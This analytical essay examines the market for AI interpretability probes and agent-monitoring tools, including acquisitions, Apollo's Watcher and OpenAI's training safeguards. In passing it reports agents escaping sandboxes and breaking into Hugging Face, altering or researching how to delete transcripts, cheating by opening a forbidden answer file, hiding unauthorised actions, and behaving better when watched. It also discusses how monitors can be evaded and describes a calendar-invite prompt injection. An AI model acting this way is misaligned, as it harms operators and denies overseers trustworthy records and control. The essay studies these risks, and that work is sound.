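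Goodfire's tool, Silico, requires access to a model's internals, so the company looks for customers that train or adapt their own models. PocketOS accessed Claude through Cursor and couldn't have used Silico on it. The market for such tools is therefore much smaller than the market for permissions and backups. But companies that train models can judge better than most buyers whether an interpretability tool works, which reduces the lemons problem.

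Other sellers are smaller or sell something slightly different. Guide Labs, which raised about $9 million, builds language models that are meant to be readable from the start. Martian uses interpretability research in a service that sends each request to an AI model likely to answer it well at a low price. Its customers are mostly buying cheaper answers, an example of the pull toward adjacent products that worries Hobbhahn. Transluce, which studies models' internals and behaviour, is a non-profit.

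### Finding the cause of a fault

A robotics team worked with Goodfire on a robot that behaved unstably. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that they traced the behaviour to brittle features inside the model, but gives no figure for the time or money this saved.

The cheaper alternative to finding the cause of a robot's failures is to add examples of them to the training data and retrain. If each attempt costs $200,000 and the team would need five, finding the cause first and retraining once saves $800,000, minus the cost of the investigation. If two attempts would have been enough, it saves only $200,000, minus the same cost. Interpretability is therefore worth most for faults that would otherwise take many attempts to fix, in models that are expensive to retrain.

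Many costly faults can be caught without interpretability tools. To argue that there is demand for such tools, Contrary Research cites a 2023 error by Google's chatbot Bard that wiped more than $100 billion off the company's market value. Bard had made a false claim about a space telescope in promotional material, which someone could have caught with a search engine.

### Detectors that use a model's internal activity

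The simplest interpretability product is a linear probe, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls "the dumbest possible technique". In its example, a model has three neurons, and their average activity when the model processes text about cats is 0.8, 0 and 0.35. To check a new text, the probe multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number and adds the results. A text that produces activity of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 scores about 0.67, which suggests it is about cats, while one that produces 0.1, 0.9 and 0 scores only 0.08. Real probes use thousands of neurons, and researchers usually fit the numbers to examples both with and without the concept.

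Probes need little extra computation because they use internal activity the model has already produced while writing its answer. The usual alternative, having a second language model read the answer, requires another run of a large model.

One commercial use of interpretability tools is to stop a model from reasoning longer than it needs to. Goodfire found that models sometimes settle on an answer internally and then keep writing out their reasoning. A probe that detects this can reduce token use by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy. A fixed limit on reasoning length would also reduce token use, and it requires no access to the model's internals, but it would cut off reasoning on hard problems as well as easy ones.

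Developers also use probes for safety. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* reports that Anthropic uses them to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that probes are the first layer of the monitoring OpenAI expanded after the attack on Hugging Face. Other models then review the agent's reasoning and tool use, and AI investigators can read the full transcript before deciding whether to call a person. When OpenAI replayed the attack, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

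A monitor that reads only text might have done almost as well. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report, which estimates that its existing monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both figures come from OpenAI, and the replay tested all the layers together, so it can't show how much the probes contributed.

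The better argument for probes is that agents can alter their transcripts. Henry notes that OpenAI's agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete them. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out better ones it had missed. A probe doesn't depend on the transcript, although it can miss a fault for other reasons. METR's investigation relied mainly on transcripts and messages, and METR couldn't run the main model involved.

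### Changing what a model learns

Developers can also use a probe's score as part of the reward during training. Goodfire says it cut a language model's hallucinations by 58% this way, with no decline on standard benchmarks. It also says each intervention cost about one-ninetieth as much as using a second language model as a judge. The judge might still be worth the extra cost if training with it reduces hallucinations by more than 58%.

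In November 2026 Goodfire applied the idea to cheating. It gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers, which it told them not to open. Under ordinary training the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe to penalise them, and says the technique sharply reduces cheating. Booth reports that in early tests the technique also made models less likely to flatter users, and medical-imaging models less likely to rely on misleading clues. But Goodfire has tested it only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones.

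A log of which files the model opened would catch this kind of cheating without interpretability tools. The experiment is still useful because researchers can use the log to check reliably whether the probe worked. The probe would be more useful for faults that leave no such record, such as a model that changes its answer to please a user. Those are also the cases where it is hardest to tell whether the training worked.

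Rewarding a model for scoring well on a probe may also teach it to evade the probe, just as other penalties for cheating can teach it to evade detection. In his 2025 essay, Amodei compared interpretability to a test set, the examples that researchers keep out of training so that they can check the result independently. A company that trains against its deception probe loses that independent check unless it keeps other probes out of training. Customers have a clear reason to pay for the training because it improves the product, but they have less reason to insist that the company keep other probes in reserve.

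### Learning biology from models

Some customers want to learn what a model has discovered about the world. Prima Mente trained a model to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. According to SiliconANGLE, Goodfire found that the model relied mainly on the lengths of the fragments, which the scientific literature hadn't linked to diagnosing the disease. Goodfire and the Arc Institute also found features in the genome model Evo 2 that correspond to known biological structures, such as the stretches of DNA that code for proteins.

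Simpler methods compete here too. Cancer researchers already study the lengths of DNA fragments, so a biologist could have tested whether those lengths indicate Alzheimer's without using a neural network. Interpretability helped by suggesting which of many possible signals to test. The Evo 2 features mostly matched known biology, which makes the method more credible, but a laboratory would pay more for new discoveries.

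Goodfire reports that feeding information from inside a materials-design model back into the design process produced about 30% more candidates with the desired properties. If 20 of every 100 designs were good before, 26 would be good with the feedback. A customer could also get 26 good designs by having the original model produce 130, so the feedback is worth buying only if it costs less than making and checking the extra 30 designs.

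This demand has little to do with AI safety, but it funds people and software that could later work on other models. How much would transfer is uncertain, since a genome model doesn't try to mislead the people testing it.

### DeepMind's results and the argument over reverse-engineering

Much of the early excitement about interpretability was about sparse autoencoders, a more ambitious tool than probes. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list, then tries to reconstruct the original activity from them. Researchers hoped that each feature would have a clear meaning because only a few are active at once. Anthropic used this method to extract its 30 million features.

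In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from using autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised in ways absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly. Detectors limited to a small number of autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar disguises, and retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team gave autoencoder research a lower priority, although it still found autoencoders useful for noticing misleading patterns in datasets.

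Other researchers had similar trouble. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapping the same model got different features, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" might activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text. When people tried to use the maps for practical tasks such as lie detection, simpler methods generally did at least as well.

DeepMind's team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. Henry quotes the team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. The team now starts from a specific safety problem, tries the simplest method first and measures progress on a task, and a sensible customer would choose interpretability tools in much the same way.

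In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that years of work on explaining networks from their smallest parts had produced little of practical use. They doubted that anyone could compress a model with billions of numbers into an explanation a person could understand. They wanted researchers to study large patterns of activity that represent concepts such as honesty, much as meteorologists predict storms without following every molecule. The probes that OpenAI and Anthropic use are closer to this approach than to a complete map of the network.

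Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had already conceded part of this in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He expected neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour to prove that a model was safe, but he thought interpretability was worth having as a fallible extra layer of defence. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, still defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), partly because understanding the mechanism helps when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they can when a model might be scheming. A customer who sees only behaviour has no immediate use for telling those explanations apart.

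In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that earlier researchers, himself included, had misread neurons that seemed to combine unrelated concepts. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata thinks it simply detects a V shape. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, with help from newer AI tools, he now believes that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, is roughly 90%.

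Reactions to the research were mixed. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers it important but warns that the two figures in the rise from 1.7% to 90% aren't directly comparable. He also quotes an observer who found interpretability specialists much calmer about the research than other OpenAI staff. Altman was interested in it during the talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

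Nanda's objection matters most for safety. He told Hindustan Times that it would be hard to guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with a harmless main meaning could do something dangerous in combination with others. Even without such combinations, gaps in understanding add up. If a behaviour depends on 20 neurons and researchers have an independent 90% chance of understanding each one, they have only a 12% chance of understanding all 20. At 98% per neuron, the chance is still only 67%. Cammarata's partial answer is that each neuron researchers understand makes its neighbours easier to interpret, so mapping a whole network might be easier than finding one vague concept, such as deception, in a mostly unmapped one. He also suggests that studying a network's own mechanisms in this way might be most of what researchers need, and he labels only this further suggestion highly speculative.

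### Demand inside the laboratories

AI developers have the most to gain from interpretability, since they own the models and can look inside them. In his 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He imagined something like a brain scan before release, to check for a tendency to lie or seek power as well as for ordinary weaknesses. He expected a commercial advantage mainly in industries where customers value an explanation for each decision. But a bank that has to explain a refused loan can often manage with an approximate list of factors, so those customers may not pay for such a scan.

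In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model only through an API, did not. This suggests that access to a model's internals helps, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

Anthropic has since made interpretability part of its reviews of new models. In its 2025 review of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed the model's internal activity related to being tested, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Behavioural tests alone could have missed this, because the model behaved better when it recognised a test. In its April 2026 review of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that features related to concealment were active while early versions of the model were hiding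 unauthorised actions. No customer ordered the search for these hidden failures, although business customers may find the published results reassuring.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to watch training runs for unexpected behaviour and help with debugging. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though Goodfire will also publish some.

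It is hard to say how much of this demand is commercial. Debugging a training run has obvious business value, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it. But OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord. Altman had also promised something similar in September, after the attack on Hugging Face and a matching pledge from Anthropic. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers say the assessors' access is much narrower than Altman promised. Narrow access may be enough to debug a training run but too little to judge the whole company's safety work.

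### Which parts customers pull forward

Customers pay most readily for tools that detect a known fault. A developer can collect examples of hallucinations, train a probe on half of them and count how many of the rest it catches. The price is low, and the result improves a product or reduces a bill. Debugging sells for similar reasons, since the customer can see whether the fault is gone, for example whether a robot has stopped shaking. Probes that detect cheating are becoming easier to sell now that cheating has caused expensive accidents.

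A full account of a model's goals is much harder to sell. There is no simple test of whether the account is complete, and customers can fix most faults without a full account. For example, a hypothetical company might spend $1 million explaining the features behind its model's known faults and save $3 million. Explaining the remaining features would cost another $10 million, with no savings the company could predict, so it would stop after the first million. If the model had a dangerous goal that hadn't yet affected its behaviour, the evidence would probably be in the unexplained features.

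The history of steam power suggests that companies can sell a technology for a long time without a theory of how it works. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares today's AI to steam engines, which engineers improved and sold long before thermodynamics explained them. It also says that solving interpretability would allow, among other things, near-perfect supervision of a running model and switching off the parts that deceive. A company would pay a great deal for these capabilities if they were on sale, but it would have to fund uncertain research first.

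Commercial money does fund some basic interpretability research. While working for a venture-funded start-up, Cammarata made the most ambitious recent claim about reading whole networks, and Goodfire says it will keep investing in basic research. But Cammarata's work was supported by investment, which depends on what investors and founders believe. If Goodfire's sales come mostly from debugging and inexpensive probes, its managers will eventually have to decide how much of that income to spend on questions its customers haven't asked.

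## The market for tools that monitor and restrict agents

Tools that restrict an agent's access and monitor its actions also work on rented AI models, so their market is much wider than Goodfire's. Between 2024 and 2026, large security firms agreed to pay nearly $4 billion for start-ups that protect AI models and agents.

If companies pay for tools that monitor and restrict agents, premise 1 holds for those tools. Premise 3 also requires the tools to catch the most dangerous failures, and buyers differ in which failures they worry about. Many worry about outside attackers or careless employees, others about a faulty agent, and a few about an agent that works against its operator.

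### From the access token to the audit log

A coding agent asked to free up space on a test server first needs an account or an access token. Identity software controls which people and programs can use which systems. Security departments buy it mainly because thieves steal credentials and employees grant more access than a job requires. SailPoint, which sells this software, bought the agent-security start-up Entro for a reported $200 million (Deutscher, 2026, *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*).

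The agent then starts work, ideally in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage it can do. At this stage the buyer worries about the agent itself. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September 2026 Nvidia offered an open-source platform designed to stop agents from breaking out of sandboxes. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so it can profit from free software that makes companies more willing to run agents. Anthropic instead agreed in October to buy Opaque Systems, which uses hardware protections to let organisations run AI on sensitive data. These protections mostly guard the data against unauthorised people.

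As an agent reads files and messages, a filter can check them for prompt injection, which means instructions an attacker has hidden in ordinary text. *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) gives an example from the security company F5, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a calendar invitation. The agent follows it and exposes files and passwords, although it has permission for every step. F5's filter is meant to block the instruction while still letting the agent read the invitation. Check Point and CrowdStrike sell similar filters to security departments. Filters can also check outgoing data, such as a customer's personal details that an employee pastes into a chatbot.

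Suppose the agent decides to free up space by deleting a storage volume that the company needs. Its token is valid and no attacker has interfered, so neither the identity software nor the filter would stop it. A monitor that compares the action with the task might. Zenity's platform learns what each agent is for and which systems it can reach, then enforces limits. CrowdStrike's product, Falcon Guardian, runs on the employee's computer and can also inspect the agent's network traffic. In its November announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) argues that tools that watch only the network can't stop an action on the computer. Its president has in mind a customer who is worried about a faulty agent. He says that every week agents hit an obstacle and do things nobody authorised.

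The company can also require a person to approve risky actions. Bluebear sells this control to engineering and security leaders, according to its AWS product page, *Bluebear Security*. CrowdStrike's "kill switch" lets an administrator stop a running agent and prevent it from restarting. Both depend on people using them. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* cites a 2025 survey by the security company Snyk in which 80% of developers said they bypassed their organisation's security policies for AI code. Snyk and Apollo both sell security tools, so they benefit if readers think existing rules don't work. But even developers of AI models can fail to act on an alert. OpenAI did not act on a security tool's warning in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

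Finally, the company can keep a record of what the agent did. CrowdStrike is buying Fiddler, whose software traces agents' reasoning and tool use and logs them for audits. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's chief executive, who calls Fiddler "the flight recorder for every agent" and expects regulators and boards to ask what an agent did. Compliance departments therefore have a reason to buy the software even if they aren't worried about a particular failure, and an insurer might ask for the same log.

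### What the acquisitions show

| Buyer | Start-up | Date | Reported price | What the buyer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | 2024–25 | About $500 million | Checks on AI models |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | 2024–25 | $650–700 million | Protection for AI models and applications |
| Check Point | Lakera | 2024–25 | About $300 million | Limits on language models and agents in use |
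| F5 | CalypsoAI | 2024–25 | $180 million | Defences for models in use |
| SailPoint | Entro | June 2026 | $200 million | Agent security |
| CrowdStrike | Fiddler | November 2026 | About $400 million | Monitoring and records of agents' actions |
| CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | November 2026 | About $95 million | Simulated attacks on models and agents |
| F5 | Zenity | December 2026 | About $700 million | Limits based on each agent's task |

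Most of the earlier prices come from *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, by the research firm Forrester, which counted eight acquisitions in 18 months. The prices it lists add up to roughly $2.6 billion. It lists $650 million for Protect AI, while the *M&A Annual Review 2025* from Morrison Foerster, the law firm that advised the buyer, lists $700 million. *CrowdStrike To Reportedly Buy AI Security Startups For $495M*, from Asianet Newsable, attributes the prices of CrowdStrike's deals to the Wall Street Journal.

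Totals like these depend heavily on what counts as AI security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) describes Varonis, which Proofpoint agreed to buy for $6.3 billion in October, as an AI security specialist. But Proofpoint wants it partly for access controls and data loss prevention, which companies needed long before they had agents. Including that deal would more than double the total.

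The prices also reflect what security firms expect to earn, which can differ from what customers already spend. Forrester says the buyers wanted skilled staff and a faster route to market, and above all didn't want to be the only big vendor without an AI security product. That is a reason to buy a start-up even when few customers are asking for its product. Globes' *Upwind acquires Israeli AI security startup Aegis* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which Upwind paid an estimated $30 million in shares for a nine-month-old start-up with no customers or revenue. But Forrester says buyers also looked for early signs of success with large companies, so at least some of the start-ups had paying customers.

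Forrester expects most customers to get these tools as additions to security software they already use. This would spread the tools quickly, because companies wouldn't have to look for a monitor. But a company that gets a monitor as part of a larger contract has less reason to compare it with others, which makes the lemons problem worse.

Firms' advertising suggests that demand for these tools follows visible accidents. The announcement in Digitalisation World's *Palo Alto Networks to acquire Protect AI* described "threat actors" who tamper with training data or inject prompts. By November 2026, after a year in which agents had deleted databases and broken into other companies, CrowdStrike was advertising protection from agents that exceed their authority. The change is only partial, since F5's main example in December was still an outside attacker.

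### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research started as a non-profit that tested models for deception, before customers asked for protection from misbehaving agents. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, which can make a profit for investors but must also pursue a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its research and tests was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn wrote that computing might become the largest item in Apollo's budget. He thought an organisation could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that investors provide money faster than philanthropists do.

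Luthien, another non-profit working on agent safety, also became a for-profit company and complained that grants were slow. It switched partly because it had joined a start-up programme that accepts only for-profit companies.

Apollo took some precautions against commercial pressure drawing it away from its mission. It reserved one of its three board seats, and a second if the board grows to six, for directors who are independent of Apollo and its funders and can put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts about AI, took the first of these seats. Philanthropists still pay for Apollo's governance work and some of its research, so the company doesn't have to find a customer for everything it does.

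Apollo began with coding agents because they leave detailed logs and companies already use them widely. Hobbhahn argues that a common problem gives researchers far more evidence and faster feedback than a rare one, and that customers' data would help Apollo understand real failures. Apollo Research's *Apollo's product vision* (2026) describes a longer-term plan to move from single agents to teams of agents, and then to companies run by agents. It warns that if such a company accidentally rewards agents for hiding failures, they will learn to deceive.

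Watcher is a product that engineers install alongside Claude Code or OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It gives every action a risk score before the action runs. It approves routine steps such as reading a file, but if an agent is about to leak a password or dismantle a live system, it blocks the action and explains why. Security teams can use a second part of Watcher to search past sessions for problems. Security teams also set limits that engineers can't change, and engineers can adjust the rest.

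Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* claims that the monitor catches 93% of severe failures, wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless actions and adds 3 to 5% to the cost of running an agent. If these figures are right, a company that spends $100,000 a year on agents would pay at most $5,000 for monitoring. It would recover that money if severe failures would otherwise cost it more than about $5,400 a year, far less than the cost of losing a customer database.

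False alarms may be a bigger obstacle than price. Apollo says a coding agent can take hundreds of actions a minute. At 200 harmless actions a minute, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce two alarms every minute. Reducing that to about one an hour would require a rate of about 0.01%. Watcher can deal with some flagged actions without asking anyone, so an engineer wouldn't see every alarm, but developers will try to bypass a monitor that interrupts them too often.

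Apollo later made Watcher free and let anyone sign up. This could bring in many users and a lot of data, and some users may pay later. But because the tool is free, the number of users is weak evidence of what companies would pay to stop misbehaving agents.

### Pilots with Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI already had their own monitors and worked with Apollo Research to find weaknesses in them. Apollo's *AI Agent Monitoring* describes a pilot on Anthropic's auto mode, which decides whether Claude Code may take its next action. In September 2026, Apollo ran a second pilot, this time on a similar check from OpenAI called Codex auto-review. It is now working with OpenAI to fix the vulnerabilities it found. In October, Apollo said it would concentrate on assessing whole monitoring systems from inside an AI developer, and it has since agreed to do this at OpenAI.

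The pilots are good evidence that developers value outside expertise on monitoring. They also suggest that a separate monitor may be hard to sell, because a customer that gets auto mode with Claude Code may see no reason to add another product. An independent monitor can still apply the same rules to agents from several providers, and its maker has no reason to hide an agent's faults. Customers who use only one provider's agents may not think these advantages are worth paying for.

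### What OpenAI does inside its own walls

Most of the tools customers buy protect them from agents they deploy. Developers also have to control a model during training and internal use, before it reaches any customer. Business Today reports that OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations for its most advanced models, along with its staff's use of Codex. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company monitors these models in most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. The commitment allows exceptions, but it covers the internal work in which an agent can most easily do damage.

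During training, OpenAI is least certain what a model will try to do, so it depends more on monitoring and sandboxes and gives models no live internet access. Once employees or customers use the model for real work, the model needs wider access, and OpenAI depends more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

On 28 September the company also called for written evidence of safety before a developer continues any large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this evidence should ideally amount to a safety case, a structured argument about risk of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. The Indian Express lists several of the guidelines:

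- Developers should penalise models that exploit their tests, and set thresholds for blocking a run if a model recognises that it is being tested.
- Automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, because training might otherwise teach the model to hide its plans.
- Developers should store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them.
- A live monitor should alert a person on call and pause the run automatically before it causes harm.

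These guidelines deal with hidden failures much more directly than most commercial products do. A developer can have good business reasons to follow them, since it can lose weeks of work if an agent escapes during training. But OpenAI proposed them only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They cover reinforcement learning, but not the later use of a model inside the company or by customers. OpenAI also calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft. The final decision stays with the company and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so future management could weaken the rules, as Anthropic weakened its own when it dropped its pledge to pause.

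### When the agent knows it is watched

Security firms designed many of these products for outside attackers. An agent that works against its operator already has valid credentials and a legitimate task, and it may have information about which of its actions are monitored.

| Layer | How much carries over to such an agent |
|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Almost everything, for systems the agent has no access to |
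| Isolation | Most of it, unless the agent can find a flaw in the sandbox |
| Filters | Little, because there may be no attacker's instruction to find |
| Monitor | Some, depending on how ordinary the agent can make a harmful action look |
| Human approval | Some, if the person understands what the action will do |
| Records | Most of it, if the agent can't alter them and someone knows what to look for |

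Companies can restrict an agent's permissions only so much, because a useful agent needs a lot of access. Apollo points out that coding agents often have the same permissions as the engineers who run them, and a company can't take those away without losing much of the agent's value.

Monitors that learn what is normal have a different weakness. F5 plans to use the traffic it inspects to train Zenity's models of agents' behaviour. The models should help detect an agent whose behaviour suddenly changes because an attacker has taken control of it. But if an agent has cut corners since the day it was installed, the monitor learns to treat that as normal.

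Detecting such an agent may also become harder over time. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research says models appear better aligned when they reason about oversight, and it expects future models to understand more about when people are watching them. If an agent behaves well only because a monitor is running, the monitor will detect no misbehavior, and the operator might then remove the monitor as a waste of money.

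Buyers can't learn much from vendors' advertised figures about how well a monitor catches deliberate, well-hidden failures. Suppose a monitor faces 1,000 severe failures, of which 990 are accidents and 10 are deliberate and well hidden. If it catches 93% of the accidents and 2 of the 10 deliberate failures, its overall rate is 92.3%. Improving it to catch 8 of the 10 might take years of research and would raise the overall rate only to 92.9%.

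Apollo Research describes Watcher in a job advertisement, *apollo research is hiring across watcher product engineering*, as one of the few security products that try to tackle deception and attempts to subvert oversight. A competitor that caught none of the ten deliberate failures could still advertise a detection rate of 92%.

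## Whether the tools would exist without safety-focused researchers

Premise 5 is that people without a safety motive can and will build interpretability and control tools. Apollo Research was testing models for deception before customers asked for protection from it, so we can't tell from its products whether people without that concern would have built them. A proper test would compare our history with one in which every safety-focused researcher had chosen another career. That comparison is impossible, so the best evidence comes from who started each kind of tool, what companies publish, and how developers with many safety-focused staff differ from developers with few.

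### How mechanistic interpretability began

Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers about image models. The articles explained "circuits", groups of connected neurons that together do one job. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to distrust. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that most affected a model's answer.

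Some of the group moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Many people who joined the field after that came from outside machine learning and believed that language models could threaten humanity and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, gave the field millions of dollars. A training programme called MATS, supported by a charity concerned with existential risk, became an important route into the field. OpenAI and Anthropic also paid salaries, though Amodei has said that Anthropic's early investment had no commercial value.

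Academics were already looking inside neural networks for reasons other than safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this work back to the 1980s and describes researchers in 2015 and 2016 who found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or negation. By 2018, language researchers had a popular workshop on the subject. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that safety-motivated newcomers often reinvented methods these academics had already published.

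One of those academic methods is the probe, which OpenAI and Anthropic now use to flag problems. From about 2016, language researchers trained probes to test whether a network's internal activity encoded properties such as grammar or sentence length. Sparse autoencoders also build on decades of earlier research. Both methods could probably have reached companies without a safety movement, but someone would still have needed a reason to train a probe to detect deception instead of grammar.

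The newcomers also made their own discoveries. If a language model reads "ABABA", it can predict "B" because one part of the network finds an earlier "A" and another part attends to whatever came after it. Academics had described individual parts of this kind, but Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Anthropic's researchers with explaining how pairs of them work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe also attribute much of the field's recent growth to the safety-motivated community. Some of that growth is relabeling, since students and grant applicants have good reasons to call their work mechanistic. That work would probably exist under another name without safety funding.

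### Where control tools come from

Permissions, sandboxes and audit logs existed decades before AI agents. Companies wanted them for keeping out intruders and limiting the damage from careless employees, and they bought monitoring software to detect server failures. Premise 5 is therefore easy to accept for the restricted access token that would have saved PocketOS's database. It also fits LIME and SHAP, which came from university researchers.

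Research on controlling untrusted models began at Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, where Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues published the founding paper in December 2023. In one of their protocols, a very capable model that may be working against its developer writes code. A weaker model, which the developer can assume is safe, then checks the code for backdoors (hidden flaws that someone could exploit). As of September 2024, Delaney and colleagues knew of no other paper explicitly about control, though researchers had already used models to help people evaluate other models.

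Companies had the necessary technology, so they might have built a similar monitor without Redwood, but they had less reason to ask whether it would still work against a model trying to beat it. Delaney and colleagues speculate that a company might dislike publicity about control research, because such research considers the possibility that the company's models have unwanted intentions.

Of the firms that now sell these tools, CrowdStrike and F5 come from computer security, and Apollo comes from AI safety. Nick Cammarata, who did Goodfire's recent work on interpreting neurons, had earlier co-written an OpenAI paper that used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. Delaney and colleagues credit that project to OpenAI's Superalignment team, a safety group that the company disbanded in 2024. Investors paid for Goodfire and Apollo to grow, but safety-focused researchers had already developed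 much of the firms' expertise.

### What three developers chose to publish

Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best, then considered the incentives of reputation, regulation and usefulness for each category.

| Area | Papers | Main business reason for the research | What they expected companies to do |
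|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 (39%) | Makes chatbots much more helpful | Continue, mostly with methods that pay off soon |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 (24%) | Attracts skilled staff and might help improve models | Continue |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 (13%) | Allows AI in higher-stakes work | Continue |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Gives regulators and customers evidence | Continue |
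| Power-seeking | 3 (4%) | Little until AI systems behave this way | Do somewhat more |
| Honesty | 3 (4%) | Makes products more reliable | Do somewhat more |
| Safety by design | 2 (3%) | None soon | Neglect it |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 (3%) | Protects reputation and helps with privacy law | Do somewhat more |
| Deliberately misbehaving test models | 1 (1%) | Little, and the results could invite regulation | Neglect it |
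| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Agents will have to work with other agents | Neglect it |
| Control | 0 | Might allow the use of a model the company doesn't trust | Do somewhat more |

Business reasons explain the top row well but interpretability far less well. Most customers don't notice interpretability, although it impresses engineers a company might want to hire. It could help a company comply with rules that require explanations, but a company might also fear that progress would bring those rules sooner. It benefits products only indirectly, because nobody knows in advance which improvements a better understanding will lead to.

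Delaney and colleagues suspected that the number of interpretability papers reflected Anthropic's values and history more than general incentives. They attributed 12 of 17 papers to Anthropic in their text but counted 19 in the category as a whole, so Anthropic's share was either 71% or 63%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were selling similar products but wrote only five or seven of the papers between them.

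The gap may also exist because Anthropic published its results. OpenAI and DeepMind could use them for free, and might have done more themselves if Anthropic had done less.

A reader of the study asked why control wasn't among the neglected areas, given that companies had published nothing on it and seemed to have little reason to start. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to take it up if outside researchers showed that it was promising. Something like this has happened, since OpenAI and Anthropic now monitor their own agents and let outsiders attack the monitors. But they had assumed that someone outside the companies would supply the idea first.

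### The neglected areas since 2024

Companies have since published some work in two of the three areas that Delaney and colleagues expected them to neglect. One is deliberately building models that misbehave, so that researchers can test safety methods on them. For example, Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective in 2025. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this exception because Anthropic's researchers pioneered the approach and the company might continue with it even against its commercial interests, such as avoiding the legal risk of knowing about a fault.

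Research on how AI systems interact has a clearer commercial use now that companies want to run teams of agents. A 2026 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that such teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. A company selling teams of agents would want to know this, but it might prefer not to tell its customers. DeepMind had also published relevant work before 2024, including a set of tests for cooperation, but the original count missed it.

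Safety by design has depended more on public money. Delaney and colleagues point to £59 million from a British government research agency for AI systems that come with mathematical proofs of safety. The recent corporate examples in the other two areas both come from Anthropic, so they are weak evidence about what a company with few safety-focused staff would do.

### Comparing developers

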